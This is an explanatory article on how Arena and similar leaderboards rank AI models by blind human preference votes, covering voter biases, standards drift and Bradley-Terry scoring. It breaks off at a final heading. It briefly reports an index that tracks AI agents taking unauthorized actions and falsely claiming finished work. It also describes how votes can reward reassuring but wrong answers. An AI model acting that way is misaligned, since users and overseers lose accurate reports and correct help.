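# Ranking AI Systems by Human Preference Votes: How It Works, What It Rewards and What Models Learn From It

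## What preference rankings are and who relies on them

A preference ranking ranks AI models using people's votes on which of two answers is better. The largest platform for these rankings is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Anyone can vote there.

A voter types a request, for instance for a letter asking a landlord to repair a boiler, and two answers appear side by side without the models' names. The voter reads both and can continue talking to the two models for a few turns if the first answers don't settle the choice. The voter then votes for one of the answers, for a tie, or for "both are bad". After the vote, the site shows which models wrote the answers, and the voter can start again with two new models drawn at random. LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), describes this routine. From the start, the founders counted only votes cast before the names were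 shown. Each comparison is called a battle, and a vote that names a winner is called a decisive vote.

The systems being ranked are language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what text comes next. The voter's request is the prompt, and the model answers by predicting a continuation of it, a word or part of a word at a time. A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, and may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, called post-training, which uses worked examples and ratings of the model's answers to push it towards replies that people find useful. Post-training determines much of what a voter notices in a battle, such as an answer's length, its warmth and whether it is formatted as a bulleted list.

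Some abilities can be measured without votes, using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A program can mark a multiple-choice paper or check a sum. The boiler letter has no answer key, and two good letters might not share a sentence, so a program that compared them with a sample letter would mostly measure how closely they resembled it. LMSYS turned to people for this reason. The test collections of the time took their questions from academic datasets and had programs mark the answers, which works badly for open-ended questions. LMSYS had also tried using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to judge a chatbot LMSYS had built, but that gave it no way to rate a growing number of models or to add a new one with little extra work.

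Arena's text table now lists 427 models, which form about 91,000 possible pairs, far too many to test each one thoroughly. Votes on pairs can still produce a ranking, because two models that have rarely or never been compared can be ranked through the opponents they share. A new model needs relatively few battles to get a usable score.

### From a Berkeley project to a company

LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 4,700 votes in the site's first week and used them to rank nine models. LMSYS's own model, Vicuna-13B, came first, but voters couldn't see which answers were from it, so the result is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million votes on over 100 models in their 2024 conference slides for *Chatbot Arena*, and listed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the laboratories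 that had adopted the platform. By April 2025, Arena had passed three million votes and 400 public models, and had run more than 300 tests of models before their release.

That same month the project became a company. Wei-Lin Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos, both postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley, founded it with Ion Stoica, the Berkeley professor who had advised them, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). Investors put in $100 million in May 2025, at a reported valuation of $600 million. Angelopoulos said at the time that "it's outgrown an academic project," according to PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025). The site was called LMArena by then, and it became Arena in January 2026.

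Voting is free, and the platform sold nothing for its first two years. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses a detailed account of how models perform with Arena's users. The following January, LMArena (2026) announced a further $150 million of investment at a valuation of $1.7 billion and put its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at more than $30 million. Six months later its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported annualized revenue of $100 million in *$100M in eight months*, along with more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. He cautioned that customers pay for what they use, so a good month does not commit them to spending the same in the next. In October 2026 investors added $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, about five times that of May 2025,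 and Arena was by then claiming tens of millions of visitors a month, according to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*.

Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, whose models it also ranks. The January announcement named OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. Arena describes itself as a neutral third party, but these payments give it a reason to keep its largest customers content. They don't prove that any score is wrong, and voters don't know whose answer they are reading. Critics have already fought with Arena over how it lets developers test unreleased models in private.

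Many people besides the paying customers act on the rankings. The Next Web noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch a model. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, mentions no stake in the ranking. He gives no tally to support the figure, so it is best taken as an informed observer's impression of the scores' influence.

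Other companies also collect human votes on AI output, so The Next Web's claim that Arena had no direct competitor left after the start-up Yupp closed in March 2026 is true only on a narrow definition. Scale AI, which sells human-labelled training data to AI developers, runs SEAL Showdown, a ranking of chat models with roughly 7,400 to 23,800 votes per entry in March 2026. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company better known for an index built from fixed tests, collects blind votes on generated images, video and speech. Design Arena asks people to vote on designs and small apps. It had about 5.3 million users in August 2026, according to *Design Arena*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies.

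### The text standings in late November 2026

Arena keeps separate tables for text, web development, search, images, video and several other kinds of work. People usually mean the text table when they say "the Arena ranking". On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes for the text table. This count is more relevant to judging how reliable the text scores are than the 82 million votes Angelopoulos reported for the whole platform. The rows below come from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's weekly summary of Arena's tables, for the week ending 29 November.

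| Rank | Model | Developer | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 |

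The word in brackets is a setting for how much effort the model spends on an answer. The score puts a model's wins and losses on a scale like that of chess ratings, and the figure after it is the margin of error, which shrinks as the model gets more votes. Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, has a margin of error of ten points on some 4,000 votes, while Claude Opus 4.6, with twenty times as many votes, has one of three points. IT之家 treats models as tied if their scores differ by less than the margin of error, and by that rule the top two are tied.

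The gaps between models are also smaller than they look. On the chess scale, Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon means it should win about 51 of every 100 decisive votes between them. Granite 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model from IBM, had 1305 points on the same board, 222 behind Carbon. Even so, it should win about 22 of every 100 decisive votes against the leader. Presumably many everyday requests are easy enough for both models, so people vote according to taste.

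Models rank differently depending on the task. Claude Fable 5.2, eighth on text, was first on Arena's table for front-end web development, where Carbon was fourth. OpenAI had no model in the top fifteen on text, but its GPT-6 Astra was sixth in web development. The two tables list some models at different effort settings, so the comparison is loose. A high rank on the text table is evidence about everyday chat rather than a general measure of ability.

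### Two uses for one vote

Each battle produces a record of the prompt, the two answers and the voter's choice. Arena uses these records to rank finished models, but they can also serve as training data for new ones.

Developers usually train a new model on these votes indirectly. They first use many records of this kind to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training adjusts the reward model until answers that won their battles tend to get higher numbers than answers that lost. It can then grade answers in place of the voters, and can grade far more than people would be willing to. During post-training, the new model writes answers, the reward model grades them, and the developer adjusts the new model to produce more answers like those with high grades.

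Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this happens with Arena's own votes. The company's January 2026 announcement was about evaluations that help its customers improve their models, and a developer can do that without training on the votes, by testing several versions and releasing the one voters like best. Still, Angelopoulos told reporters that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human judgements for post-training. Sacra found that Design Arena's revenue comes mainly from private evaluations and from preference data that it sells to AI developers. Angelopoulos has also told Arena's voters that they are "guiding AI towards your values", which is a claim about future models as well as present ones.

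The same fault in the votes does different damage depending on whether they are used to rank models or to train them. Suppose voters prefer longer answers, whether or not the extra length helps. In a ranking, that preference puts some models a few places too high, and an informed reader can allow for it. If a developer trains on those votes, the next model writes longer answers, wins more battles and rises in the ranking. This looks like progress even though the answers are no more helpful, and everyone who uses the new model gets the longer answers, including people who have never voted.

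Whether this is worrying depends on when the answer that wins the vote isn't the better one. Chiang and colleagues meant votes to track quality closely, and their slides describe human satisfaction as "the ultimate end-to-end metric". That position is quite strong for the boiler letter, because the voter will be the one sending it, knows the landlord, and can judge everything that matters by reading it. It is much weaker for a parent who asks what dose of a medicine to give a child. The parent can see which answer is clearer and more reassuring, but probably can't see which one gives the right dose. A clearer answer with the wrong dose can still win, and that vote looks the same as a vote for a correct answer.

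In the current standings, Claude Opus 4.6 is seventh with 1503 points. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model from the same developer, entered the table in late November in 30th place with 1482, which means it should win about 47 of every 100 decisive votes against Opus 4.6. Anthropic had promoted the later model for programming and multi-step reasoning. The scores are consistent with the later model being slightly worse at everyday chat, but also with its improvements being in work that voters can't judge by reading two answers side by side.

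Arena no longer relies on votes alone. In June 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it opened a table for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. It ranked them partly on what users did, such as whether they downloaded the file the model had made. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorized actions, false attributions and false claims of finished work. A voter comparing two polished answers could easily miss all of these. OpenAI's models took the top places in the preliminary version of the index, but none of them made the top fifteen in the text table about six weeks later.

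## Collecting the votes

The operator of a preference ranking decides who votes, who writes the prompts, which models are compared, how the voting buttons are labeled and which votes to discard. These decisions affect which model ranks higher, and better statistics can correct only some of the distortion afterwards.

### Who votes

Any visitor to Arena can vote, and voters aren't paid. About 90,000 people voted in its first nine months, but they weren't representative of people who use AI. In its 2024 paper on the platform, LMSYS expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. According to Arena's *FAQ*, students and everyday users now take part too, but Arena gives no figures.

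SEAL Showdown, Scale AI's rival ranking, admits only verified users and allows each person one account. This reduces the number of votes but lets the operator know who is voting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that the median user is 31 and that 88.6% of users have a college education, with 32% of users in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Scale AI worked out education levels from users' résumés. Chatbot users don't normally submit résumés, so many of these users may have come through the company's recruitment of paid data workers, though it doesn't state how it found them.

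A few heavy users can also dominate an open site. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the Arena votes it examined. On Showdown, 95% of the total comes from people with fewer than 20 battles each.

### Who writes the prompt

Arena's voters write their own prompts, so they know what a useful answer would look like. LMSYS left the prompt box empty to attract people with real requests, and when it sorted the prompts by topic, it found about 600 groups, the largest with only 1% of the total. Arena's video ranking used to include votes from members of an online community who hadn't written the prompt, but since Arena moved the voting to its own website, only the prompt's author can vote. New prompts also make it hard for developers to prepare answers in advance, and Arena estimates that around 70% of each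 month's prompts are new.

The drawback is that visitors' interests shape the result. LMSYS took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge answers from GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2-70b. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming but 53% on film recommendations. If more film fans visited, the two models would score closer together, even if neither had changed. Difficult requests are scarce on both platforms. Arena classed 5.5% of its prompts as expert-level in November 2025, and coding and reasoning together made up about 16% of Showdown's prompts.

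An operator can supply the prompts instead. Under the rules in *Voting*, TTS Arena, a ranking of computer-generated speech, counts a vote only if the sentence came unchanged from its own pool. Every model then gets the same kind of test, but developers can prepare their models for a pool they know, and voters judge sentences they have no use for.

### Which models meet

The simplest rule draws every pair equally often, which spends many votes on contests with an obvious winner. LMSYS devised a rule that favours pairs where one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. The chance of drawing a pair is proportional to

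√(V/n) − √(V/(n+1))

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and V is the variance of its results, meaning how much they scatter. Evenly matched models have the most scattered results, so they meet more often. The rule also draws a pair with 100 votes about eight times as often as an equally variable pair with 400.

In a simulation based on real Arena scores, estimating the win rates between models to a set precision took 6,800 votes with pairs drawn at random and 4,400 with this rule. The saving was much smaller for the scores in the league table, which took 17,200 votes with random pairs and 16,400 with the rule. A new operator who only wants a league table could draw pairs at random and need only slightly more votes.

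Operators have other reasons to draw models unevenly. Arena has acknowledged showing the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out Arena's current policy, says that public models typically have equal chances of being drawn, with adjustments for the user experience and the integrity of the ranking. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the table.

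Arena draws some pairs of models more often than others, and corrects for this by giving more weight to votes from the rarer pairs. A vote from a pair that appears half as often counts twice as much. Arena claims that this keeps the scores unbiased whatever the drawing rule. The claim is reasonable for the mix of opponents, but the weights can't correct for changes in who visits or what they ask, which matters when one model's votes date from a year before another's.

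### What the buttons say

Two of Arena's four buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", are for votes without a winner. From May 2023 to August 2024 they received 18.7% and 17.0% of votes, together more than a third. TTS Arena offers only two choices and no way to skip, so every vote has a winner, but voters who can't tell the answers apart have to guess.

Ties are hard to interpret. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned the usual practice of treating them like draws in chess. A draw in chess is some evidence that the players are about equally strong, but two models may tie because the voter asked an easy question, such as what the capital of France is.

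People disagree more about whether to offer a "both are bad" button. Atla, a company that ran a ranking of models that grade other models' work, left it out, and users complained in a discussion started by ChuckMcSneed, *Add "both bad" option*. One said that when both models gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to work he thought deserved a 2, he couldn't mark them down. Atla replied that a win for either side and a tie already cover every case, and that adding "both bad" would lead to "both good" and "both mediocre". Atla is right about ranking the models, since rejecting both answers doesn't show which was better. But developers can learn from "both bad" votes where even the best models fail, which they could hardly learn from wins and losses.

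Showdown replaced "tie" with "both good", which leaves no obvious button for two middling answers. NVIDIA gives its annotators five grades, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, plus "both bad" and a skip option. The extra detail is only useful if people mean the same thing by "strongly". LMSYS asked people to compare answers instead of scoring them because it couldn't expect a large crowd to share a scoring standard.

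### Which votes to discard

Arena leaves out votes cast after the models' names appear and votes from its side-by-side mode, where users pick the models themselves. It also removes conversations that reveal a model's identity. LMSYS originally did this by searching for names such as "Claude" or "OpenAI", which presumably also removed some innocent questions about those companies. A separate moderation tool flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe.

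Other filters deal with accidents. In September 2025 a popular Google image model attracted so many new visitors that people began asking text-only models for pictures, and Arena excluded those battles. A month later it excluded the rare battles in which a model was paired with itself. In January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently to all votes, and the rankings barely changed.

Careless voters are harder to catch. LMSYS's early method compared each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models, and flagged people whose choices, taken together, were too improbable. LMSYS tested it on 25 users who had typed nonsense or sent "hi" a hundred times, and on 25 ordinary users. At the more cautious of two settings, it caught 13 of the careless users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. Arena added a filter for anomalous voters to its pipeline in September 2025.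 Random votes pull the scores closer together without favouring any model. However, too strict a filter would remove people with sincere but unusual tastes. People who rig votes are a more serious problem because they can imitate ordinary voters.

### Visitors who come to compare, and users who are interrupted

Arena's visitors usually arrive intending to compare models, so some of their prompts are tests, such as a riddle meant to make a model fail. Showdown is designed to collect votes while people are using AI for something else. The user chats with a model of their choice, and the app occasionally offers a comparison. If the user accepts, the current model and a second model, whose name is hidden, both answer the next message. After the vote, the app reveals the names and continues the chat from the winning answer, or from the current model's answer if there is a tie.

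The user has to accept or decline before seeing either answer. If users could decline afterwards, they might do so whenever the choice was difficult, and the remaining votes would exaggerate the differences between models.

Interrupting chats brings its own biases. One of the two models is always the one the user picked, and the earlier answers in the conversation came from it, so Scale AI adjusts the scores for any advantage in being the current model. Without a correction, popular models would also dominate the battles, since far more people chat with GPT-4.1 than with any other model. Scale AI therefore draws a pool of pairs by much the same rule as LMSYS and waits for someone who is already using one of the two models in a pair. The resulting battles are spread more evenly across models than the chats are, though they don't match the rule exactly.

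Scale AI argues that its voters are casual users, noting that about 60% took part in three or fewer battles. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even heavy users would take part in few battles if the app offered comparisons only occasionally.

Arena has since added a similar design while keeping its own. In early 2026 it began inserting occasional battles into direct chats, where a user talks to one chosen model. After voting, the user returns to the chat. From March this experiment, called Battles in Direct, turned 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles, and in May Arena began counting the votes in its rankings. Unlike Showdown, Arena picks both models at random, so the user's chosen model might not be one of them. The prompts were longer and harder than in ordinary battles, with more coding and more detailed instructions.

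Arena found two biases in these votes that it hadn't seen before. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena didn't publish the size of the biases or explain them. Interrupted users may click the first acceptable answer to get back to work, which would explain the preference for the left. They may also have chosen the earlier model because they like its style, and other models from the same company probably write in a similar way.

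The second bias could do more harm, because a company whose models are popular in direct chat would collect extra wins for all of them. The position bias adds noise but favors no particular model, as long as each model appears on the left half the time. Arena corrects for both by estimating the size of each bias when it calculates the scores. It also drops battles that the user skips, so every remaining vote is for a winner, and the votes don't show how often both answers were poor.

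### How often voters agreed with experts

LMSYS checked its early votes against more careful judges. It took battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, apparently 160 against each, and gave them to graduate students at Berkeley. These experts didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with search engines and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

The table gives the share of battles on which two judges agreed. The figure in brackets is a rough estimate of how often they would have agreed by chance, if each had picked GPT-4-Turbo as often as they actually did but without regard to the answers. The estimate excludes ties.

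| GPT-4-Turbo against | Voters and Expert 1 | Voters and Expert 2 | Expert 1 and Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% (75%) | 77.8% (73%) | 89.8% (79%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% (67%) | 83.1% (71%) | 79.4% (76%) |

LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality, but the level of agreement expected by chance makes the result less impressive. GPT-4-Turbo was so much stronger than its opponents that any two judges who usually preferred it would agree most of the time, and in one comparison the voters agreed with the experts no more often than that. The experts didn't always agree with each other either, which LMSYS attributed mostly to prompts without a single right answer.

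Voters also picked GPT-4-Turbo less often than the experts did, though both groups put the models in the same order. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81% of the time with voters, and 89% and 87% with the two experts. The gap was similar or larger against GPT-3.5-Turbo. LMSYS attributed most of the extra disagreement to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. All of these models are now old, and the check included no evenly matched pair, where spotting an error would matter most.

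### Voters became harder to please

People often complain that a chatbot has got worse. The developer may have changed it, but its users may also have come to expect more. Chen and colleagues separated these explanations using Arena's public record of votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between models that hadn't changed, which were either dated versions that developers promise not to change or models whose files anyone can download. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

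They then followed each pair of models over time, so that the arrival of better or worse models couldn't affect the result. Within a pair, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-to-late 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters' preferences between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, when people cast 92% of these votes, "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. A rise or fall in that share of up to about two points over those seven months or so would still fit the data. The share fell by as much as nine points in 2023, but there are few votes from those months and they cover only a small set of early models. The evidence for stable preferences is good for 2024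 but weak before then.

To test whether harder prompts explained the pattern, Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language and difficulty and for whether they involved code or mathematics. The rise shrank only slightly, to 1.63 points a month, and was 1.30 on easy English prompts with a single question. It also appeared in periods when Arena's web page didn't change, and among models whose answers had stayed the same length, which makes hidden changes to the models a less likely explanation. These checks are fairly convincing, although the record contains no prompt text, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical questions.

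The voters themselves seem to have changed. Among those active for at least a month, the same voter's "both are bad" share rose by 1.90 points a month. The share of newcomers whose first vote rejected both answers also rose, by 1.25 points with each month of arrival, presumably because they had used better AI elsewhere. Voters were identified by network address, so some of these "voters" may be households or offices. Meeting a strong model in one battle didn't make people harsher in the next, so their standards seem to rise gradually.

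The two kinds of judgement can diverge when a voter's standards rise. Suppose a voter would give two answers 6 and 5 out of 10. In 2023 she accepts anything above 4, so she votes for the first. A year later she expects at least 7, so she presses "both are bad", although she still thinks the first answer is better. She needs a standard to call both answers bad, but she can tell which is better just by comparing them.

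The example doesn't guarantee that rankings will stay stable as voters' standards rise. Higher standards leave some battles without a winner, and the stronger model's share of wins in the remaining battles stays the same only if it would have won the others about as often. That seems to have been the case in 2024. But if a ranking counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, as Chen and colleagues' own strength ratings do, the gap between two models will shrink as more people choose that option.

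Anyone who uses the "both are bad" share to monitor a model therefore needs to correct it. Chen and colleagues tested a correction on 18 unchanged models with plenty of votes. For each model, they used all the unchanged pairs that didn't include it to estimate how far the share had moved each month. They then subtracted that movement from the votes on the model's own pairs and checked whether any trend was left. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Afterwards the average was 0.19 points, and only three models still had a significant rise.

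An operator has to keep some old, unchanged models among those that voters compare. If rejections of another model rise by five points over a summer and rejections of the unchanged models rise by the same amount, that model probably hasn't got worse. The old models still answer new prompts, so a stricter check would be to save some prompts with their answers and show them to voters again. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking two questions after every battle, which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, instead of using one button to record both.

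We can't tell from the votes whether people demanded better answers or just noticed more of the faults. The record ends in August 2024, so the drift may have slowed since. Operators shouldn't always correct for the drift. If people now rely on AI for work where mistakes matter more, an answer that was good enough in 2023 may no longer be good enough for them. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the corrected figure next to the raw one.

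## Turning votes into scores

Arena ranks models using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that estimates each AI model's strength while allowing for the strength of its opponents. Ranking models by the share of battles they win would be simplest, but models on Arena don't all meet the same opponents equally often, so one could get a high share just by meeting weak opponents. The formula dates from 1929 and is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952.

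### Strengths and win rates

Bradley-Terry gives each AI model a single number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where e is about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap a − b, or s(a − b) for short. It equals 50% when the two models are equally strong, and approaches 100% as A pulls ahead.

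The formula is easier to understand as odds. A should win e^(a − b) battles for every battle that B wins. If A beats B 60–40, its odds are 1.5 to 1, and the gap in strength is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405. Odds multiply along a chain of opponents, so a ranking can predict the result between two models that voters have never compared directly. If B also beats C at 1.5 to 1, A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time.

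Predictions depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength changes none of them. Whoever calculates the strengths therefore has to choose a zero point. LMSYS set one model's strength to zero.

### Finding the strengths that fit the votes

Suppose voters compare three models, with 100 votes on each pair. A beats B 60–40, B beats C 60–40, and A beats C 70–30. No set of strengths reproduces all three results exactly, because the first two imply that A should beat C 69.2% of the time, not 70%. The usual solution is to choose the strengths that make the observed votes as probable as possible. The probability of the votes, given a set of strengths, is the likelihood:

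L = product of s(xᵢ − xⱼ)^wᵢⱼ over every ordered pair of models

Here xᵢ is the strength of model i, and wᵢⱼ is the number of times it beat model j. In the example, the pair A and B contributes s(a − b)^60 × s(b − a)^40.

Setting the derivative of the logarithm of L to zero gives a simple condition: each model's expected number of wins must equal its actual number. A won 130 of its 200 battles, B won 100 and C won 70. The results are symmetrical around B, so the strengths have the form d, 0 and −d, and A's wins give the equation

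100 s(d) + 100 s(2d) = 130

The solution is d ≈ 0.417. With these strengths, A should beat B 60.3% of the time and C 69.7% of the time, which is close to the real results. The votes are about 200,000 times as probable with these strengths as they would be if all three models were equally strong.

When every pair gets the same number of votes, as here, the order of the strengths always matches the order of total wins. The two orders can differ when votes are spread unevenly across pairs. Suppose a fourth model, D, meets only C and beats it 60–40. D has won 60% of its battles and B only 50%, but the fit puts D slightly below B because all of D's wins came against the weakest model.

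Operators can do this calculation with standard software because it is a logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote becomes a row in a table with one column per model. The row has +1 under one model in the battle, −1 under the other and 0 everywhere else, and the outcome is 1 if the model marked +1 won. The regression finds a weight for each column, and those weights are the models' strengths. It minimizes cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so it gives the same strengths as maximizing the likelihood.

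The table can also have columns for other influences on the vote. Arena added two such columns for the biases it found when it interrupted people's chats, and style control works the same way. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil used several columns for each competitor in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, so that an agent's strength is the sum of separate strengths for its parts, such as its model and its tools.

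### From strengths to points

Arena reports strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where a model's win rate against another is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)) and the gap is its score minus its opponent's. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. To convert strengths to this scale, an operator multiplies each one by 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, which is about 173.7, and then adds a constant. In the example, A is therefore about 72 points above B, and B is about 72 points above C. If B has 1000 points, A has about 1072 and C has about 928.

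| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 18 | 52.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Between closely matched models, ten points are worth about 1.4 percentage points of win rate.

The correct multiplier depends on whether the strengths are exponents of e or of 10. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which matches the chess scale only for exponents of 10. Applying it to strengths from the formula above, which are exponents of e, would wrongly turn a 100-point lead into 230 points.

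In December 2025 LMArena released the code that computes its rankings as a free package, which can also rank basketball teams or video-game players. Outsiders can use the code to check the method, but they can't reproduce the current table because the company publishes only a fraction of its votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless claims that anyone can audit the ranking with the code and the public votes.

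The documentation for LMArena's *Arena-Rank* package includes a ranking based on votes released in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash came tenth with 1061, so the leader should have beaten the tenth model about 59% of the time. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro was 18 points ahead of OpenAI's o3, which corresponds to an expected win rate of less than 53%. The leader's 1124 can't be compared with the 1527 at the top of the November 2026 table to measure progress, because the two calculations may not have set zero at the same point.

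### Why Arena stopped updating scores vote by vote

Arena began with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. After every battle, each model's rating changes by this rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the win rate from the chess formula. K controls how far a single battle can move a rating.

Unfortunately, the order of the votes affects the ratings. Suppose two models start at 1000 points and K is 32. The winner of the first battle gains 16 points, so the ratings are 1016 and 984. If the other model wins the rematch, it gains about 17.5 points because its win was slightly less likely. Each model has then won once, but the more recent winner leads by about 1001.5 to 998.5.

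Favouring recent games makes sense in chess because players improve and decline. Updating one game at a time also lets chess organizers adjust ratings without collecting every past game. In a late 2023 post, Arena explained that its situation was different, since it had the full record of votes and most models don't change after release. It had also struggled to find a value of K that kept the ratings stable but let strong newcomers rise quickly. As a workaround, it had shuffled the votes into 1,000 orders and calculated Elo ratings for each. This made the scores stable, but the margins of error were too wide because they included variation caused by the order of the votes.

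A single Bradley-Terry fit over all the votes doesn't depend on their order. When Arena compared this method with its old one, the average ratings were very similar and the rankings almost identical. The main improvement was that the margins of error better reflected how many votes each model had.

Tang and colleagues later found another weakness in Elo. They replayed three sets of Arena battles in date order and predicted each result before updating the ratings. Elo's accuracy was typically 3.6 percentage points lower than that of three other rating systems, one of them a version of Bradley-Terry that also updates after every vote. Updating after every vote can still be useful when the competitors keep changing, but the ratings never settle on a final value.

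### What to do with ties

The basic Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for ties. In its 2023 post, Arena counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model, which brings scores closer together. If A beats B by 60 votes to 40, it leads by about 70 points. If another 50 voters choose "tie", A has 85 wins out of 150 and its lead falls to 47 points, although the voters who picked a winner still split 60–40.

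Counting each tie as half a win also changes what a win rate means. A 100-point lead now means an average result of 64%, including ties. If 34 of every 100 votes are ties, the leader wins 47 and loses 19, so it takes 71% of the decisive votes. The gap between the average result and the share of decisive votes grows as contests become more lopsided. If Arena still counts ties this way, the 22% expected of Granite 4.1 8B against the current leader includes half of its ties, and its share of decisive votes would be lower.

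An operator could drop the ties. In the replayed battles, where 30–40% of votes were ties, Tang and colleagues tried leaving the ratings unchanged after each tie. Predictions improved slightly, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms depending on the rating system, even though the test still included ties. Ignoring an equal number of randomly chosen votes didn't help, so the ties themselves seem to have been misleading. On battles between search tools, the Bradley-Terry version went from 46.3% correct to 47.3%. The experiment doesn't show whether dropping ties would improve a single fit over all the votes.

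A third approach gives ties their own probability. Under a formula that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, voters can't separate two answers unless the difference exceeds some threshold t. A wins with probability s(a − b − t), B wins with probability s(b − a − t), and the rest are ties. Davidson's formula, from 1970, makes the chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B proportional to

e^a : v × e^((a + b)/2) : e^b

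where v controls how common ties are. The ratio of A's wins to B's is still e^(a − b), so the strengths describe decisive votes, however many ties there are.

Both formulas predict that ties are most common between equally strong models. Tang and colleagues found little sign of this in Arena's votes, but that is weaker evidence against the formulas than it seems, because the predicted effect is slight. If equal models tie 35% of the time, Davidson's formula predicts ties 34% of the time for models 100 points apart and 32% for models 200 points apart. Tang and colleagues found that ties depended more on the prompt. Among 3,000 prompts rated by GPT-4.1, the easiest were 37% more likely than the rest to end in a tie, and the most objective were 35% more likely.

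*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested these formulas on 1,374,996 Arena votes covering 129 models. Arena co-founder Ion Stoica was one of the researchers. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes. This is close to the share for the "tie" button alone, so the researchers presumably left out "both are bad" votes. They found that using the same setting for how common ties are in every pair of models was too crude, with errors on ties above 10%. Their version gives each model one or more tie settings and combines those of the two models in a battle, so some models can tie more often than others.

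They reported that this reduced the errors on ties by a factor of about 100, measured on the same votes used to fit the formula. The gain was much smaller when they fitted it to 90% of the votes and predicted the other 10%. The typical error in the number of ties per pair fell from 67 with Rao and Kupper's original formula to 32 with ten tie settings per model. With twenty settings it rose back to 66, a sign that the formula had begun to fit random noise in the votes. On a separate measure of how closely the predicted probabilities matched the results, the ten-setting version was no better than the original. Davidson's formula with one tie setting per model improved on both measures, so it looks like the safer choice, though this rests on a single random split of the votes.

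The treatment of ties hardly affects the ranking. Ameli and colleagues compared 30 versions of the calculation, some of which ignored ties or counted them as half-wins. Any two versions put at least 98% of model pairs in the same order, and most disagreements were among lower-ranked models. Counting ties as half-wins is therefore good enough for an operator who only needs the order, but predicting how often voters will choose a winner requires a formula that includes ties explicitly.

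### What the formula assumes

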